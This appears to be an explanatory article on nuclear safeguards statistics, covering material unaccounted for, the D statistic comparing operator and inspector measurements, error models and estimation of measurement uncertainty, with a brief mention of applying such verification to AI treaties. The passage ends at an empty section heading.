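# The D Statistic and the MUF-D Test: Detecting Falsified Measurements by Comparing Operator and Inspector Data

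## Material balances, measurement error and the two ways to hide a loss

The D statistic and the MUF-D test are statistical methods for checking one party's reports of its own measurements when an outside party can re-measure only some of the items. Both come from nuclear safeguards, the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn plutonium and uranium from civil plants into weapons. The D statistic scales up the differences between the two parties' figures to cover all the material in the plant's records, and the MUF-D test uses that total to correct the plant's own accounts. The arithmetic is not specific to plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on nuclear inspection for guidance on agreements about artificial intelligence, where the figure to check might be the computing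 power used to train a model.

### Why one side measures everything and the other a sample

A plant's operator would need to account for its material even without inspections, to run the plant efficiently and keep staff safe. Treaty negotiations largely determined the inspector's role. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975) recount in *Material Accountability and Its Verification* that a committee representing more than forty countries worked out what those safeguards would be between July 1970 and February 1971. They add that the negotiators made accounting the main measure, supported by seals and cameras, because it lends itself to formal rules and leaves less to judgement than the alternatives, and states would not have accepted a less objective system.

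The committee's text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for each country's agreement. Under it, the state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material, and the agency verifies them with independent measurements. The agency must avoid needlessly duplicating the state's work, keep inspections to the minimum needed to be effective, and use random sampling to reduce costs. For a plant that processes plutonium, routine inspection may take at most 30√E person-days a year, where E is the greater of the inventory and the annual throughput in kilograms. The limit is 600 person-days for a plant with a throughput of 400 kg, and twice that for a plant four times as large.

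Re-measuring also takes time and staff and exposes people to radiation (Pillay, 1989, *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*). So the inspector sorts the declared items (single units such as drums or cans) into strata of similar items and draws a random sample from each stratum. If a diverter has taken a little from many containers, the sample has a high chance of including some of them, even though the inspector measures only a small fraction of the items precisely. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

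### The balance

A material balance applies the conservation of mass to a defined area of a plant over a defined period. Whatever was there at the start, plus whatever came in, minus whatever went out, should be there at the end. The gap between the two sides is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms make up the book inventory, which is the amount the plant should hold. The last is the physical inventory, which is the amount the operator measures. The IAEA's technical manual on safeguards statistics (1982) gives an example with an opening inventory of 1000 units, receipts of 500 and shipments of 800. The book inventory is then 700 units. If the operator finds 700, MUF is 0. If somebody has removed 100 units and the operator records the 600 that remain, MUF is 100. A positive MUF is an apparent loss,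 and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

Even when the operator is honest, a plant's balance is seldom as close to zero as the first of these. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the expected MUF is zero if a plant handles only discrete, countable items, but some non-zero MUF is normal if it handles bulk material, such as powder or solution. In a bulk plant, every term in the balance is a sum of measurements, and each measurement has a small error. Material also settles in pipes and ducts that nobody can reach, some waste streams are hard to measure, and clerks copy numbers incorrectly.

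The IAEA manual therefore separates the true MUF, the amount missing from the accounts for whatever reason, from the observed MUF, which also includes measurement error. It also warns that an operator who never measures the waste, and instead records it as the difference between what entered a process step and what left it, will always report a MUF of zero for that step. That zero is not evidence that all the material is accounted for. A long run of exact zeros from a plant that handles powder is a reason to ask how the operator calculated them.

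### Random and systematic error

How large a MUF can measurement error produce by itself? That depends heavily on the kind of error. Take the manual's case of a can of uranium dioxide powder on a scale:

observed weight = true weight + error of this scale + error of this reading

Suppose the scale reads 3 g high for every can. This is a systematic error, meaning that all items measured under the same calibration share it. The last term is a random error, which changes from one reading to the next, sometimes up and sometimes down. Suppose its standard deviation, the usual measure of its typical size, is also 3 g.

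On a single can, a random error with a standard deviation of 3 g and a systematic scale error of 3 g look equally harmless. Over 100 cans, the random errors largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 30 g because it grows with the square root of the number of cans. The scale's systematic error is the same on every can, so it adds 300 g to the total. Averaged over the cans, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 g, while the systematic error is still 3 g.

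Repeated weighing on the same scale does not reduce its systematic error. The operator can weigh a standard of known mass and correct for the offset, but the correction has its own error, which remains in every later reading. Recalibrating or switching to another scale replaces the old systematic error with a new one. Occasionally a constant offset cancels out, as in a case Avenhaus and Nakicenovic describe, where the operator weighs product batches in their container and then subtracts the weight of the empty container.

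Systematic errors can dominate the material balance of a whole plant because they accumulate across batches. In the IAEA manual's simplified plutonium plant, 40 input batches of about 10 kg each are measured with random and systematic errors whose standard deviations are 0.109 kg and 0.044 kg per batch. The random error is more than twice as large for a single batch, but over all 40 it comes to about 0.69 kg, against 1.76 kg for the systematic error. For the complete balance, including products, waste and inventories, the standard deviation of MUF is 2.585 kg. Eliminating all random error would reduce it only to about 2.35 kg.

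### When is a MUF too large?

The inspector needs a rule for telling a loss from the combined effect of measurement errors. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic use a one-sided significance test because only a positive MUF points to missing material. The null hypothesis is that nothing is missing, so the expected value of MUF is zero. The alternative is that an amount *M* is missing, so the expected value is *M*. The inspector fixes a threshold *s* in advance and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it.

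Such a rule can raise a false alarm or fail to detect missing material. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that MUF exceeds *s* when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance that MUF exceeds *s* when *M* is missing, and the chance of a miss is one minus this probability. An alarm starts a second stage of inquiry, in which the inspector tries to find out whether error, ordinary loss or diversion caused it.

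To put numbers on these chances, the test assumes that MUF follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that sums of many small independent errors tend towards. Its spread is the standard deviation σ. A loss moves the whole curve to the right by *M* and leaves the shape alone. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a safeguards program, makes the same point with pairs of curves: a given shift is easy to see when the curves are narrow and hard to see when they are wide. In symbols,

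$$s = z\,\sigma, \qquad \text{detection probability} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma} - z\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean, and *z* is the point that leaves a share α above it. For a false alarm probability of 5 percent, *z* is 1.645.

The inspector can base *M* on the "significant quantities" that the model agreement says should be detected in a timely way, though the agreement gives no figure. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures in 1977, and that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning. The present definition, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing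 losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency still uses the unit, and a report on Iran (IAEA, 2025) refers to its goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic calculated a σ of 4.126 kg of plutonium over six months at an actual reprocessing plant, Nuclear Fuel Services near Buffalo, New York. With a 5 percent false alarm probability, the threshold is then about 6.8 kg, and the formula gives a 62 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg. Lowering the false alarm probability to 1 percent would raise the threshold to 9.6 kg and reduce the chance of detection to 35 percent. Only a smaller σ can reduce false alarms and improve detection at the same time. At the manual's simplified plant, where σ is 2.585 kg, a 5 percent test would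 detect the same loss with a probability of about 93 percent.

These percentages depend on the 8 kg figure, which not everyone accepts. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, and that halving the IAEA's value would mean inspecting about twice as often, which makes any change a political question for an agency short of money. Cochran cites an earlier argument by his own organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, for cutting the values to about an eighth. At the Buffalo plant, the 5 percent test would detect a loss of 4 kg one time in four. It would detect a loss of 1 kg 8 percent of the time, only slightly above its 5 percent false alarm rate.

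### Leaving the records true, or falsifying them

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator's figures are honest but inexact. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic drop the assumption of honesty and ask how an operator would divert material, meaning remove it from its declared use. They see two strategies, since safeguards of this kind cover only declared material.

The first way to hide a loss is to take the material and leave the records unchanged. The closing inventory is then short, MUF rises by the amount taken, and the diverter hopes the inspector will attribute the gap to measurement error. That hope is reasonable at a large plant. Cochran put the usual inventory difference of reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput, and concluded that a state with a large declared plant could remove a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month without detection.

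The second strategy is falsification, in which the operator deliberately declares values that differ from the true or measured ones so that the balance closes. The operator can understate what came in, or overstate what went out or what remains. In the Buffalo example, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic imagine an operator who dilutes some input samples before analysis, so that less plutonium seems to have arrived, and concentrates product and waste samples, so that more seems to have left. Recording false numbers would have the same effect. The operator then relies on the inspector's sample missing the falsified items, or on measurement error hiding the discrepancies in those it includes. Falsification can cover only a limited loss, because the operator has a limited number of items and can misstate each by only so much. Removal with true records has no such limit, though a larger loss is easier to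 detect.

The material balance in the IAEA manual shows that MUF responds differently depending on how a loss is hidden. The example omits measurement error, and 100 units are missing in every row except the first.

| What the operator does | Opening | Receipts | Shipments | Closing | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 1000 | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Removes 100, keeps true records | 1000 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 100 |
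| Removes 100, overstates closing inventory by 100 | 1000 | 500 | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Removes 100, understates opening inventory by 100 | 900 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Removes 100, overstates shipments by 20 and closing inventory by 30 | 1000 | 500 | 820 | 630 | 50 |

The last row mixes the two strategies, and MUF reflects only the half of the loss that the falsified entries do not cover. When they cover all of it, as in the two rows above, MUF averages zero, just as it does when the operator has taken nothing. Setting *M* = 0 in the formula for the detection probability gives α, so a test with a 5 percent false alarm probability will raise an alarm in 5 percent of periods whether the operator has taken nothing, 8 kg or 80 kg. Better instruments cannot change this, because a smaller σ only narrows the distribution of MUF, which is still centred at zero.

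To find a falsified entry, the inspector has to remeasure some of the items. But if the operator has removed material and truthfully declared what is left, the operator's and inspector's figures agree except for measurement error, and the loss appears only in MUF. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic therefore have the inspector run two checks, one on MUF and one on the differences between the two sets of figures, and open an inquiry if either exceeds its threshold.

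## The D statistic

The check on the differences begins with the items that both parties have measured. For each one, the inspector subtracts the inspection result from the operator's declaration. The average of these differences estimates how much the operator overstates a typical item, and multiplying it by the number of items in the stratum estimates the overstatement for the whole stratum. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give the usual definition:

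$$D = N\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(O_j - I_j)}{n}$$

Here *N* is the number of items in the stratum, *n* is the number the inspector measures, and *O* and *I* are the operator's and inspector's figures for item *j*. If the inspector measures 30 of 100 drums and the operator's figures for them are 2 units higher on average, the differences add up to 60 units. Scaling that total up to all 100 drums gives a *D* of 200 units.

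A misstatement affects MUF differently depending on the stratum in which it occurs. The inspector therefore calculates a separate *D* for each of the plant's strata and combines them as in the material balance, adding those for opening inventory and receipts and subtracting those for shipments and closing inventory.

$$D = \sum_k A_k D_k, \qquad A_k = \pm 1$$

With these signs, *D* estimates how far the operator's misstatements have raised or lowered MUF. In the earlier example, the operator hid half of a 100-unit loss by overstating shipments by 20 and closing inventory by 30. Without measurement error, *D* is −20 − 30 = −50, the amount by which MUF falls short of the loss. An operator who understates the opening inventory by 100 produces a *D* of −100. A false entry that helps to hide a loss always makes *D* more negative, so the IAEA manual tests the plant's *D* for large negative values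 only. Within a single stratum of shipments or closing inventory, overstatement is the suspicious direction.

### Why the inspector compares item by item

If an inspector ignored the paired differences and estimated the stratum's total from the sample alone, the estimate would depend on which drums were sampled, because drums differ in content. A random sample that happened to include fuller drums would give too high a total to compare with the declared one. Suppose 100 drums hold an average of 100 units each, with a standard deviation of 50 between drums. Under the usual formula for survey samples, the total estimated from 30 drums has a standard deviation of 764 units, even if every measurement is perfect.

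An item's true content is part of both the operator's and the inspector's figures, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic give this as the reason the inspector uses the operator's data only for batches that the inspector has also measured. Pairing works only if the operator has a figure for each item. Otherwise the inspector must rely on the inspection data alone, and according to the IAEA manual, variation between items could then be a major source of error.

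### The variance of D

What remains in the difference is measurement error. As with the can on the scale, the additive model makes each party's figure the sum of the true content μ, a systematic error *S* and a random error *R*:

$$O_j = \mu_j + S_O + R_{Oj}, \qquad I_j = \mu_j + S_I + R_{Ij}$$

$$O_j - I_j = (S_O - S_I) + (R_{Oj} - R_{Ij})$$

The errors are independent, so their variances add even though the errors themselves are subtracted. If the operator's random error has a standard deviation of 6 units and the inspector's has one of 8, the difference has a random error of 10, because 36 + 64 = 100. The systematic errors combine in the same way. Averaging over *n* items divides the random variance by *n* and leaves the systematic variance alone. Multiplying the average by *N* multiplies its variance by *N*². The result is

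$$\sigma_D^2 = N^2\left(\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \sigma_S^2\right)$$

where σ_R and σ_S are the combined random and systematic standard deviations for one item. Inspectors estimate both from the paired data of earlier inspections.

Take a stratum of 100 items of about 100 units each, with a combined random error of 10 units and a combined systematic error of 2. For a sample of 30, the variance is 10,000 × (100/30 + 4) = 73,333, and the standard deviation of *D* is about 271 units. Other sample sizes give the following standard deviations:

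| Items measured | From random error | From systematic error | Standard deviation of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 200 | 374 |
| 30 | 183 | 200 | 271 |
| 50 | 141 | 200 | 245 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 224 |

For a single item, the random error is five times the systematic error, but once the inspector has measured 30 items, the systematic error contributes more to *D*. Going from 10 items to 30 reduces the standard deviation of *D* by 103 units, while the next 70 items reduce it by only 47. Measuring the whole stratum still doesn't bring it to zero, whereas it would in an error-free survey, a contrast Burr and colleagues also draw. If both parties measured every item ten times, the standard deviation would still be 202 units. More measurements under the same calibration can't reduce it below 200 units, the systematic error of 2 units multiplied by 100 items.

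Measuring under several calibrations helps because their systematic errors partly average out. The IAEA manual calculates the effect for a uranium fuel plant where inspection samples go to as many as four laboratories. Errors specific to a laboratory add 123 kg to the standard deviation of *D*, whereas they would add 181 kg if a single laboratory did all the analyses.

At the manual's plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, taking more samples does little to improve detection. Systematic errors, including those that last only for one laboratory or one period, make up 88 percent of the variance of *D*. At a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the test raises an alarm only if *D* falls below −10.2 kg of plutonium, which is larger in magnitude than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The calculated chance of detecting 5 kg of falsification is 17.2 percent with either 287 or 427 samples.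 According to the manual, the exact match is partly luck, but the two figures were expected to be close because systematic errors dominate.

### One honest stratum and one falsified one

Suppose the 100-item stratum is part of the closing inventory, so that overstating it would hide a loss. The inspector measures 30 items and finds these differences between the operator's figures and the inspection results:

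14, −6, 3, 11, −12, 8, −3, 19, −9, 2, 5, −15, 12, 0, −7, 16, 4, −11, 9, −2, 21, −8, 6, −18, 13, 1, −4, 10, −5, 3

They add up to 57, an average of 1.9, so *D* is 190 units. With a standard deviation of 271, the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm probability is 1.645 × 271, or about 445 units. Burr and colleagues use a higher threshold of three standard deviations, or 812 units, which gives a false alarm about once in 740 honest inspections. The honest stratum's *D* is below both thresholds.

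If the operator removes 8 units from every item but declares the original contents, then with the same measurement errors each difference rises by 8.

| Data set | Sum of the 30 differences | Average | D | D in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 57 | 1.9 | 190 | 0.7 |
| 8 units removed from every item | 297 | 9.9 | 990 | 3.7 |

The falsified stratum fails both tests, even though its largest difference, now 29 units, is still within three standard deviations for one item (30.6 units). Adding up the differences reveals the shift because they have all moved in the same direction. The IAEA manual cites a proof that if the operator falsifies every item in a stratum by the same amount, no statistic gives a higher probability of detection than *D*.

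The operator could also remove the same 800 units by taking 80 from each of ten items. The expected value of *D* is still 800, but its value now depends on how many of those ten items are in the sample. On average, the sample includes three of them, and each adds about 267 units to *D*. There is a 2 percent chance that the sample includes none, in which case *D* behaves as it would for an honest operator. This uncertainty raises the standard deviation of *D* from 271 to 457 units. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, like the IAEA manual, therefore use a larger variance for *D* when they calculate the chance of detecting falsification than when they set the threshold, which assumes honest records.

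### Errors that grow with the item

The additive model assumes that an instrument is as uncertain about a nearly empty drum as about a full one. Many instruments are instead wrong by a certain percentage. In the multiplicative model of Burr and colleagues, a measured value is the true content multiplied by (1 + *S* + *R*), where *S* and *R* are now relative errors. With δ_R and δ_S as the two parties' combined relative standard deviations, the variance becomes

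$$\sigma_D^2 = \frac{N}{n}\,\delta_R^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mu_j^2 \;+\; \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mu_j\Big)^2\delta_S^2 \;+\; \frac{N-n}{n}\,N\,\sigma_\mu^2\,\delta_S^2$$

where σ_μ is the standard deviation of the true contents. Pairing still removes the contents themselves from the difference, but it cannot remove their influence on the size of the errors.

The first term is the random part, where that influence comes through the squares of the contents. Suppose half the drums hold 50 units and half hold 150, and the random error is 10 percent. The errors are then 5 and 15 units, and their variances of 25 and 225 average 125. If every drum held 100 units, the variance would be 100. The second term is the systematic error on the total, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The third term arises because the sample may contain more than its share of large or small items. A scale that reads 2 percent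 high produces larger differences on large items, so scaling up a sample of mostly large items exaggerates the total effect. This term disappears when the inspector measures every item.

Suppose the same stratum of 100 items has an average content of 100 units, a standard deviation between items of 50 units, and relative errors of 10 and 2 percent. If the inspector measures 30 items, the three terms are about 41,583, 40,000 and 233, and the standard deviation of *D* is 286 units, compared with 271 in the additive model. If the inspector measures all 100 items, it is 229 units, compared with 224. In the falsified data set above, *D* would still be about 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

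Burr and colleagues report a larger effect for these error sizes, with standard deviations of 270.8 and 310.2, an increase of 15 percent. They do not give *N* or *n*. A stratum of 100 items and a sample of 30 reproduce the first number, but their equation then gives 286 for the second. No choice of *N* and *n* makes the increase larger than about 12 percent, so 310.2 appears to be a mistake.

The IAEA knew of the mismatch between the two models long before 2016. Its manual acknowledges that *D* implicitly assumes constant absolute errors, while the measurements generally have constant relative errors. It says that ratios of the operator's and inspector's figures would be more consistent, but not worth replacing a familiar statistic for. According to the manual, the difference should matter only when a stratum contains very unequal material and the inspected items are not representative of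 it. That is a good reason to define strata narrowly. Waste is harder to divide this way, and Burr and colleagues note that its contents can vary much more than those of finished product.

### Adding up the strata

To find the variance for a whole plant, the inspector has to know which measurements share an error. Random errors are independent between strata, so their variances add. A systematic error can affect several strata, in which case the inspector must add its effects with their signs before squaring.

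The uranium plant in the IAEA manual takes in 240,000 kg of uranium and sends out 238,800 kg. The inspector weighs both on the same scale, which has a systematic error of 0.044 percent. For the receipts alone, that is an uncertainty of 105 kg. But a scale that reads high overstates both the receipts and the product, and the product is subtracted in the balance, so most of the error cancels. The remaining error applies only to the 1,200 kg difference and contributes about half a kilogram to the standard deviation of *D*. If the inspector used separate scales for receipts and product, the errors would not cancel.

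### Offsetting entries, shared errors and items out of reach

Since *D* is a sum, false entries can cancel in it. Suppose the operator overstates 50 of the 100 items by 30 units each and understates the other 50 by the same amount. The expected value of *D* is zero, and the recorded total is correct, so the false entries do not hide a loss from the stratum. However, a sample of 30 will rarely contain equal numbers of overstated and understated items, and the imbalance raises the standard deviation of *D* to about 534 units. *D* would exceed the 5 percent alarm threshold about one time in five.

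Offsetting entries in different strata are more useful to a diverter. The IAEA manual describes an operator who understates the opening inventory by 100 units, removes that amount, and then understates the closing inventory by 40 so that any discrepancy looks like a consistent measurement bias. *D* is −100 + 40 = −60, although 100 units are missing. The other 40 appear in MUF, because the recorded closing inventory is 40 units below the actual one. The inspector can also examine the two strata separately, where the discrepancies of 100 and 40 do not offset each other.

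An error that both parties make is harder to deal with because it cancels out of the difference, as the true content does. This can happen when the inspector draws material for analysis with the operator's sampling equipment. If the equipment yields samples that are too rich, both parties overstate the drum's content by the same amount. An error of 5 units per item would make the total for the 100-item stratum wrong by 500 units without changing *D*. In the manual's mixed fuel plant, shared sampling errors make up about a fifth of the variance of MUF, and comparing the two parties' figures cannot reveal any of it. A diverter who could tamper with the shared equipment could falsify the records in a way that *D* cannot detect.

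*D* measures only the disagreement between the operator and the inspector, even when they share nothing. The IAEA manual treats it as an estimate of the operator's bias, assuming that the inspector's measurements have none. In the 100-item stratum, if the inspector's instrument reads 2 units low, the expected *D* is 200 even when the operator is honest.

Multiplying by *N* is justified only if every item was equally likely to be sampled. Suppose 20 of the 100 drums are behind shielding and the inspector draws all 30 from the remaining 80. If the operator has emptied the 20 and declared them full, 2,000 units are missing but the expected value of *D* is zero, and it would still be zero if the inspector measured all 80 accessible drums. The inspector can set *N* to 80, which makes *D* valid for those drums but leaves 2,000 declared units unverified. The IAEA manual excludes such cases from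 its analysis, commenting that material not made available for inspection "is clearly not safeguarded". For protection against them, the manual relies on other evidence, such as a comparison of one plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts.

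## Estimating measurement error from paired data

Whether a given *D* is suspicious depends on the standard deviation the inspector compares it with. The falsified stratum's *D* of 990 units failed the test when the inspector assumed a random error of 10 units and a systematic error of 2 units. If the systematic error were actually 6 units, the standard deviation would be 627 units, the 5 percent threshold would be 1,032 units, and the same *D* would pass.

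The inspector therefore needs good estimates of both errors. Measuring each item several times would show the random error directly, but the two parties rarely do this. Instead, the inspector has paired data from earlier inspections, with one operator measurement and one inspector measurement for each item.

### Grubbs' estimator

In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs showed how to separate the errors of two instruments that have each measured the same set of items once. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, set out the version that inspectors use. Within one inspection period, the operator's figures vary from drum to drum because the drums differ and because the operator's random error differs. The inspector's figures vary for the same two kinds of reason. If the two parties' errors are independent, only the true contents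 make both figures high or low together. The covariance, which measures how far two series rise and fall together, therefore estimates the true variation between drums:

$$\mathrm{Var}(O)=\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_{RO}^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(I)=\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_{RI}^2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(O,I)=\sigma_\mu^2$$

Subtracting the covariance from each party's variance leaves that party's random error variance. Take five drums for which both parties' figures average 100 units:

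| Drum | Operator | Inspector | Operator's deviation from 100 | Inspector's deviation from 100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 94 | −4 | −6 | 24 |
| 2 | 98 | 103 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| 3 | 100 | 97 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 102 | 105 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 104 | 101 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The products add up to 32. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of drums, gives a covariance of 8. The squared deviations add up to 40 for the operator and 80 for the inspector, so the variances are 10 and 20. The estimated random error variances are 10 − 8 = 2 for the operator and 20 − 8 = 12 for the inspector, or standard deviations of about 1.4 and 3.5 units. A scale that read 5 units high on every drum would not change these estimates, because the deviations would stay the same.

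If the inspector had read 101 on drum 2 and 103 on drum 5, instead of the other way round, the two variances would stay the same but the covariance would rise to 11. The estimate of the operator's error variance would then be 10 − 11 = −1, although a true variance cannot be negative. The true variation between drums would not have changed. With only five drums, chance alone can make the covariance exceed the operator's variance.

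The IAEA manual sets such a negative estimate to zero and assigns the whole variance of the differences, here 8, to the other party. If the covariance is negative, the manual replaces it with zero. Negative covariances do occur in real measurements. Burr and colleagues plot four pairs from each of three inspections of uranium dioxide drums, and in two of the three the inspector's figures tend to fall as the operator's rise.

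Measuring more drums improves the estimate, but only slowly if their contents vary a lot. Bonner and colleagues give a formula for the variance of Grubbs' estimate, which depends on the variation between items as well as on the measurement errors. In the 100-item stratum, the operator's and inspector's random errors had standard deviations of 6 and 8 units, so the inspector's true error variance is 64. With 30 pairs from drums that all hold the same amount, the estimate of that variance has a standard deviation of 19. If the drums' contents have a standard deviation of 50 units, the estimate's standard deviation rises to 95, and the estimate will be negative about a quarter of the time. The IAEA manual warns that the results "may be of disappointing quality" unless the errors are large compared with the scatter between items.

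*D* depends only on the two parties' combined random error. The inspector can estimate this from the variance of the differences between paired measurements, because each drum's true content cancels in the subtraction. For the same 30 pairs, the estimate is 100 with a standard deviation of 26, regardless of how much the drums' contents vary. Separate estimates for the operator and inspector still matter for MUF, which contains only the operator's errors.

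### Variation within and between periods

A systematic error is invisible within a single period because it moves every difference by the same amount. It shows up when the parties recalibrate and the average difference changes. The inspector therefore compares two kinds of variation: the scatter of differences around their own period's average, which reflects random error, and the scatter of the averages themselves. The averages would differ a little even without systematic error, so the inspector subtracts the share that random error explains:

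$$\hat\sigma_S^2=\text{variance of the period averages}-\frac{\hat\sigma_R^2}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs in each period. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, print a simulated set of 30 differences, ten from each of three periods, expressed as percentages of the operator's figures. They generated it with random and systematic errors of exactly 1 percent each, so anyone can check the method against the right answer.

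| Period | Average difference (%) | Variance around that average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 1.178 |
| 2 | −0.971 | 0.913 |
| 3 | −0.862 | 0.425 |

The three variances average 0.839, which gives a random error of 0.92 percent. The variance of the three averages is 0.599. Random error accounts for 0.839/10 = 0.084 of that, leaving 0.515, which gives a systematic error of 0.72 percent. Both estimates are too low. An inspector who used them to set a threshold for the average of ten new differences, aiming for a 5 percent false alarm rate, would set it at 1.27 percent and would raise a false alarm in 11 percent of inspections where the operator is honest.

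The estimate would be worse if the inspector had data from only periods 2 and 3. Their averages are so close together that the formula gives a systematic variance of −0.06. Because a variance can't be negative, the inspector would set it to zero and conclude that recalibration introduces no error.

### How much past data is enough

Low estimates like those in this example are not unusual. For the same design, with three periods of ten pairs each and equal random and systematic errors, the overview by Burr and colleagues considers a threshold for single items of 1.65 estimated standard deviations. This should give false alarms 5 percent of the time, but the chance that the true rate is 5 percent or lower is only 38 percent. To be 99 percent sure that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5 percent, the inspector would have to raise the multiplier to 2.94, or to 4.23 if the systematic error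 is four times the random error. Raising the threshold to make up for the shortage of past data makes falsification harder to detect. A method that assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution would need data from 130 inspection periods.

In a 2016 simulation, Burr and colleagues measured how this uncertainty affects *D*. They used a stratum of 200 items of about 1 kg each, with random errors of 1 percent for the operator and 5 percent for the inspector, and systematic errors a tenth as large. They simulated 100,000 inspection histories for each of six amounts of past data, from two periods of two pairs each to five periods of 100 pairs each, and estimated the standard deviation of *D* from each history. With only four past pairs, the estimates varied too widely to be useful.

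They also asked how many items an inspector would decide to measure based on such estimates. The target was a standard deviation of 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kg, which gives a 95 percent chance of detecting a shift of one significant quantity of plutonium at a 5 percent false alarm probability. The correct number is 22 items. The typical (root mean square) error in the inspector's number was 12.9 items with four past pairs and still 6.3 with 500.

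Taking 125 times as many pairs only halves the error, probably because 500 pairs from five periods still contain only five calibrations. Measuring more drums per visit does little to improve the estimate of the systematic variance. If that estimate happened to be zero, the formula for *D* would require 18 items, and if it were double the true value, 28. Burr and colleagues consider 100 pairs per period "unrealistically large" and say that three or five periods of ten pairs each are usually possible with reasonable resources.

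Even with five periods of ten, the estimates are imprecise. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues, the relative standard deviation of the estimate was 8 to 37 percent for the operator's random error, depending on the shape of the error distribution, and about 50 percent for the systematic error. They suggest using outside knowledge, for instance that variances cannot be negative and that the operator's laboratory is probably more precise than the inspector's portable detector. In their Bayesian version, a computer draws trial values for the errors from a range considered plausible beforehand, simulates paired data from each, and keeps the values whose simulated data resemble the real data. The result depends on that initial range. When the true values came from a range 1.3 times as wide as the assumed one, 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time.

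### Building the estimate from the steps of the measurement

Safeguards statisticians call an estimate from past pairs "top-down". In the "bottom-up" alternative, the analyst lists everything that affects a result, such as the calibration, the counting time and the thickness of the container wall, assigns an uncertainty to each, and calculates their combined effect. This method needs no operator declarations, but it leaves out any source of error the analyst has not thought of.

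Bottom-up calculations can miss much of the measurement error. One common instrument infers uranium enrichment, the share of uranium-235, from the gamma rays a container emits. It works well if the material is uniform and the container resembles those used for calibration. According to the overview by Burr and colleagues, some bottom-up calculations put the instrument's random error at less than 0.5 percent to about 1 percent, while paired data from drums of uranium dioxide showed 2 to 4 percent. Statisticians call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty". Inspectors use their detectors in plants where temperature and background radiation change, and the drums they measure are less uniform than the calibration standards. The top-down estimate from paired data is therefore more realistic for setting thresholds, provided the data have not been falsified.

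### International Target Values

An inspector with few past pairs, or a plant that wants to know whether its laboratory is good enough, can use a published benchmark. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the random and systematic errors that a typical plant laboratory or inspection should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. These values are goals and have no legal force. The agency's analysts calculate initial values from a database of more than 30 years of paired measurements at plants around the world, and outside experts then review them. Where pairs are scarce, the experts supply prospective values based on their technical knowledge. The agency used to revise the list about every ten years, but *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a change to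 continuous review.

These are some of the 2022 figures, as relative standard deviations in percent:

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titration, pure uranium compounds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Titration, plutonium oxide | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Mass spectrometry, plutonium in a hot cell, diluted samples | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Neutron counting, can of plutonium oxide | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
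| Gamma-ray enrichment, low-enriched uranium oxide | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Neutron counting, drum of plutonium waste | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Gamma-ray enrichment, cylinder of depleted uranium hexafluoride | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |

The first three methods are chemical analyses, and their figures cover only the analysis of the sample. Taking the sample adds a separate random error of 0.05 percent for uranium oxide pellets and 10 percent for dirty scrap. The other four methods measure radiation from the whole item, so the inspector can use them at the plant without opening the items.

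The operator typically declares a chemical result, and the inspector checks it with a radiation detector. For plutonium oxide, their respective errors of 0.21 and 1.1 percent combine to 1.12 percent. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the difference therefore comes from the inspector's measurement, so better chemical measurements by the operator would barely improve *D*.

### If the past data were falsified

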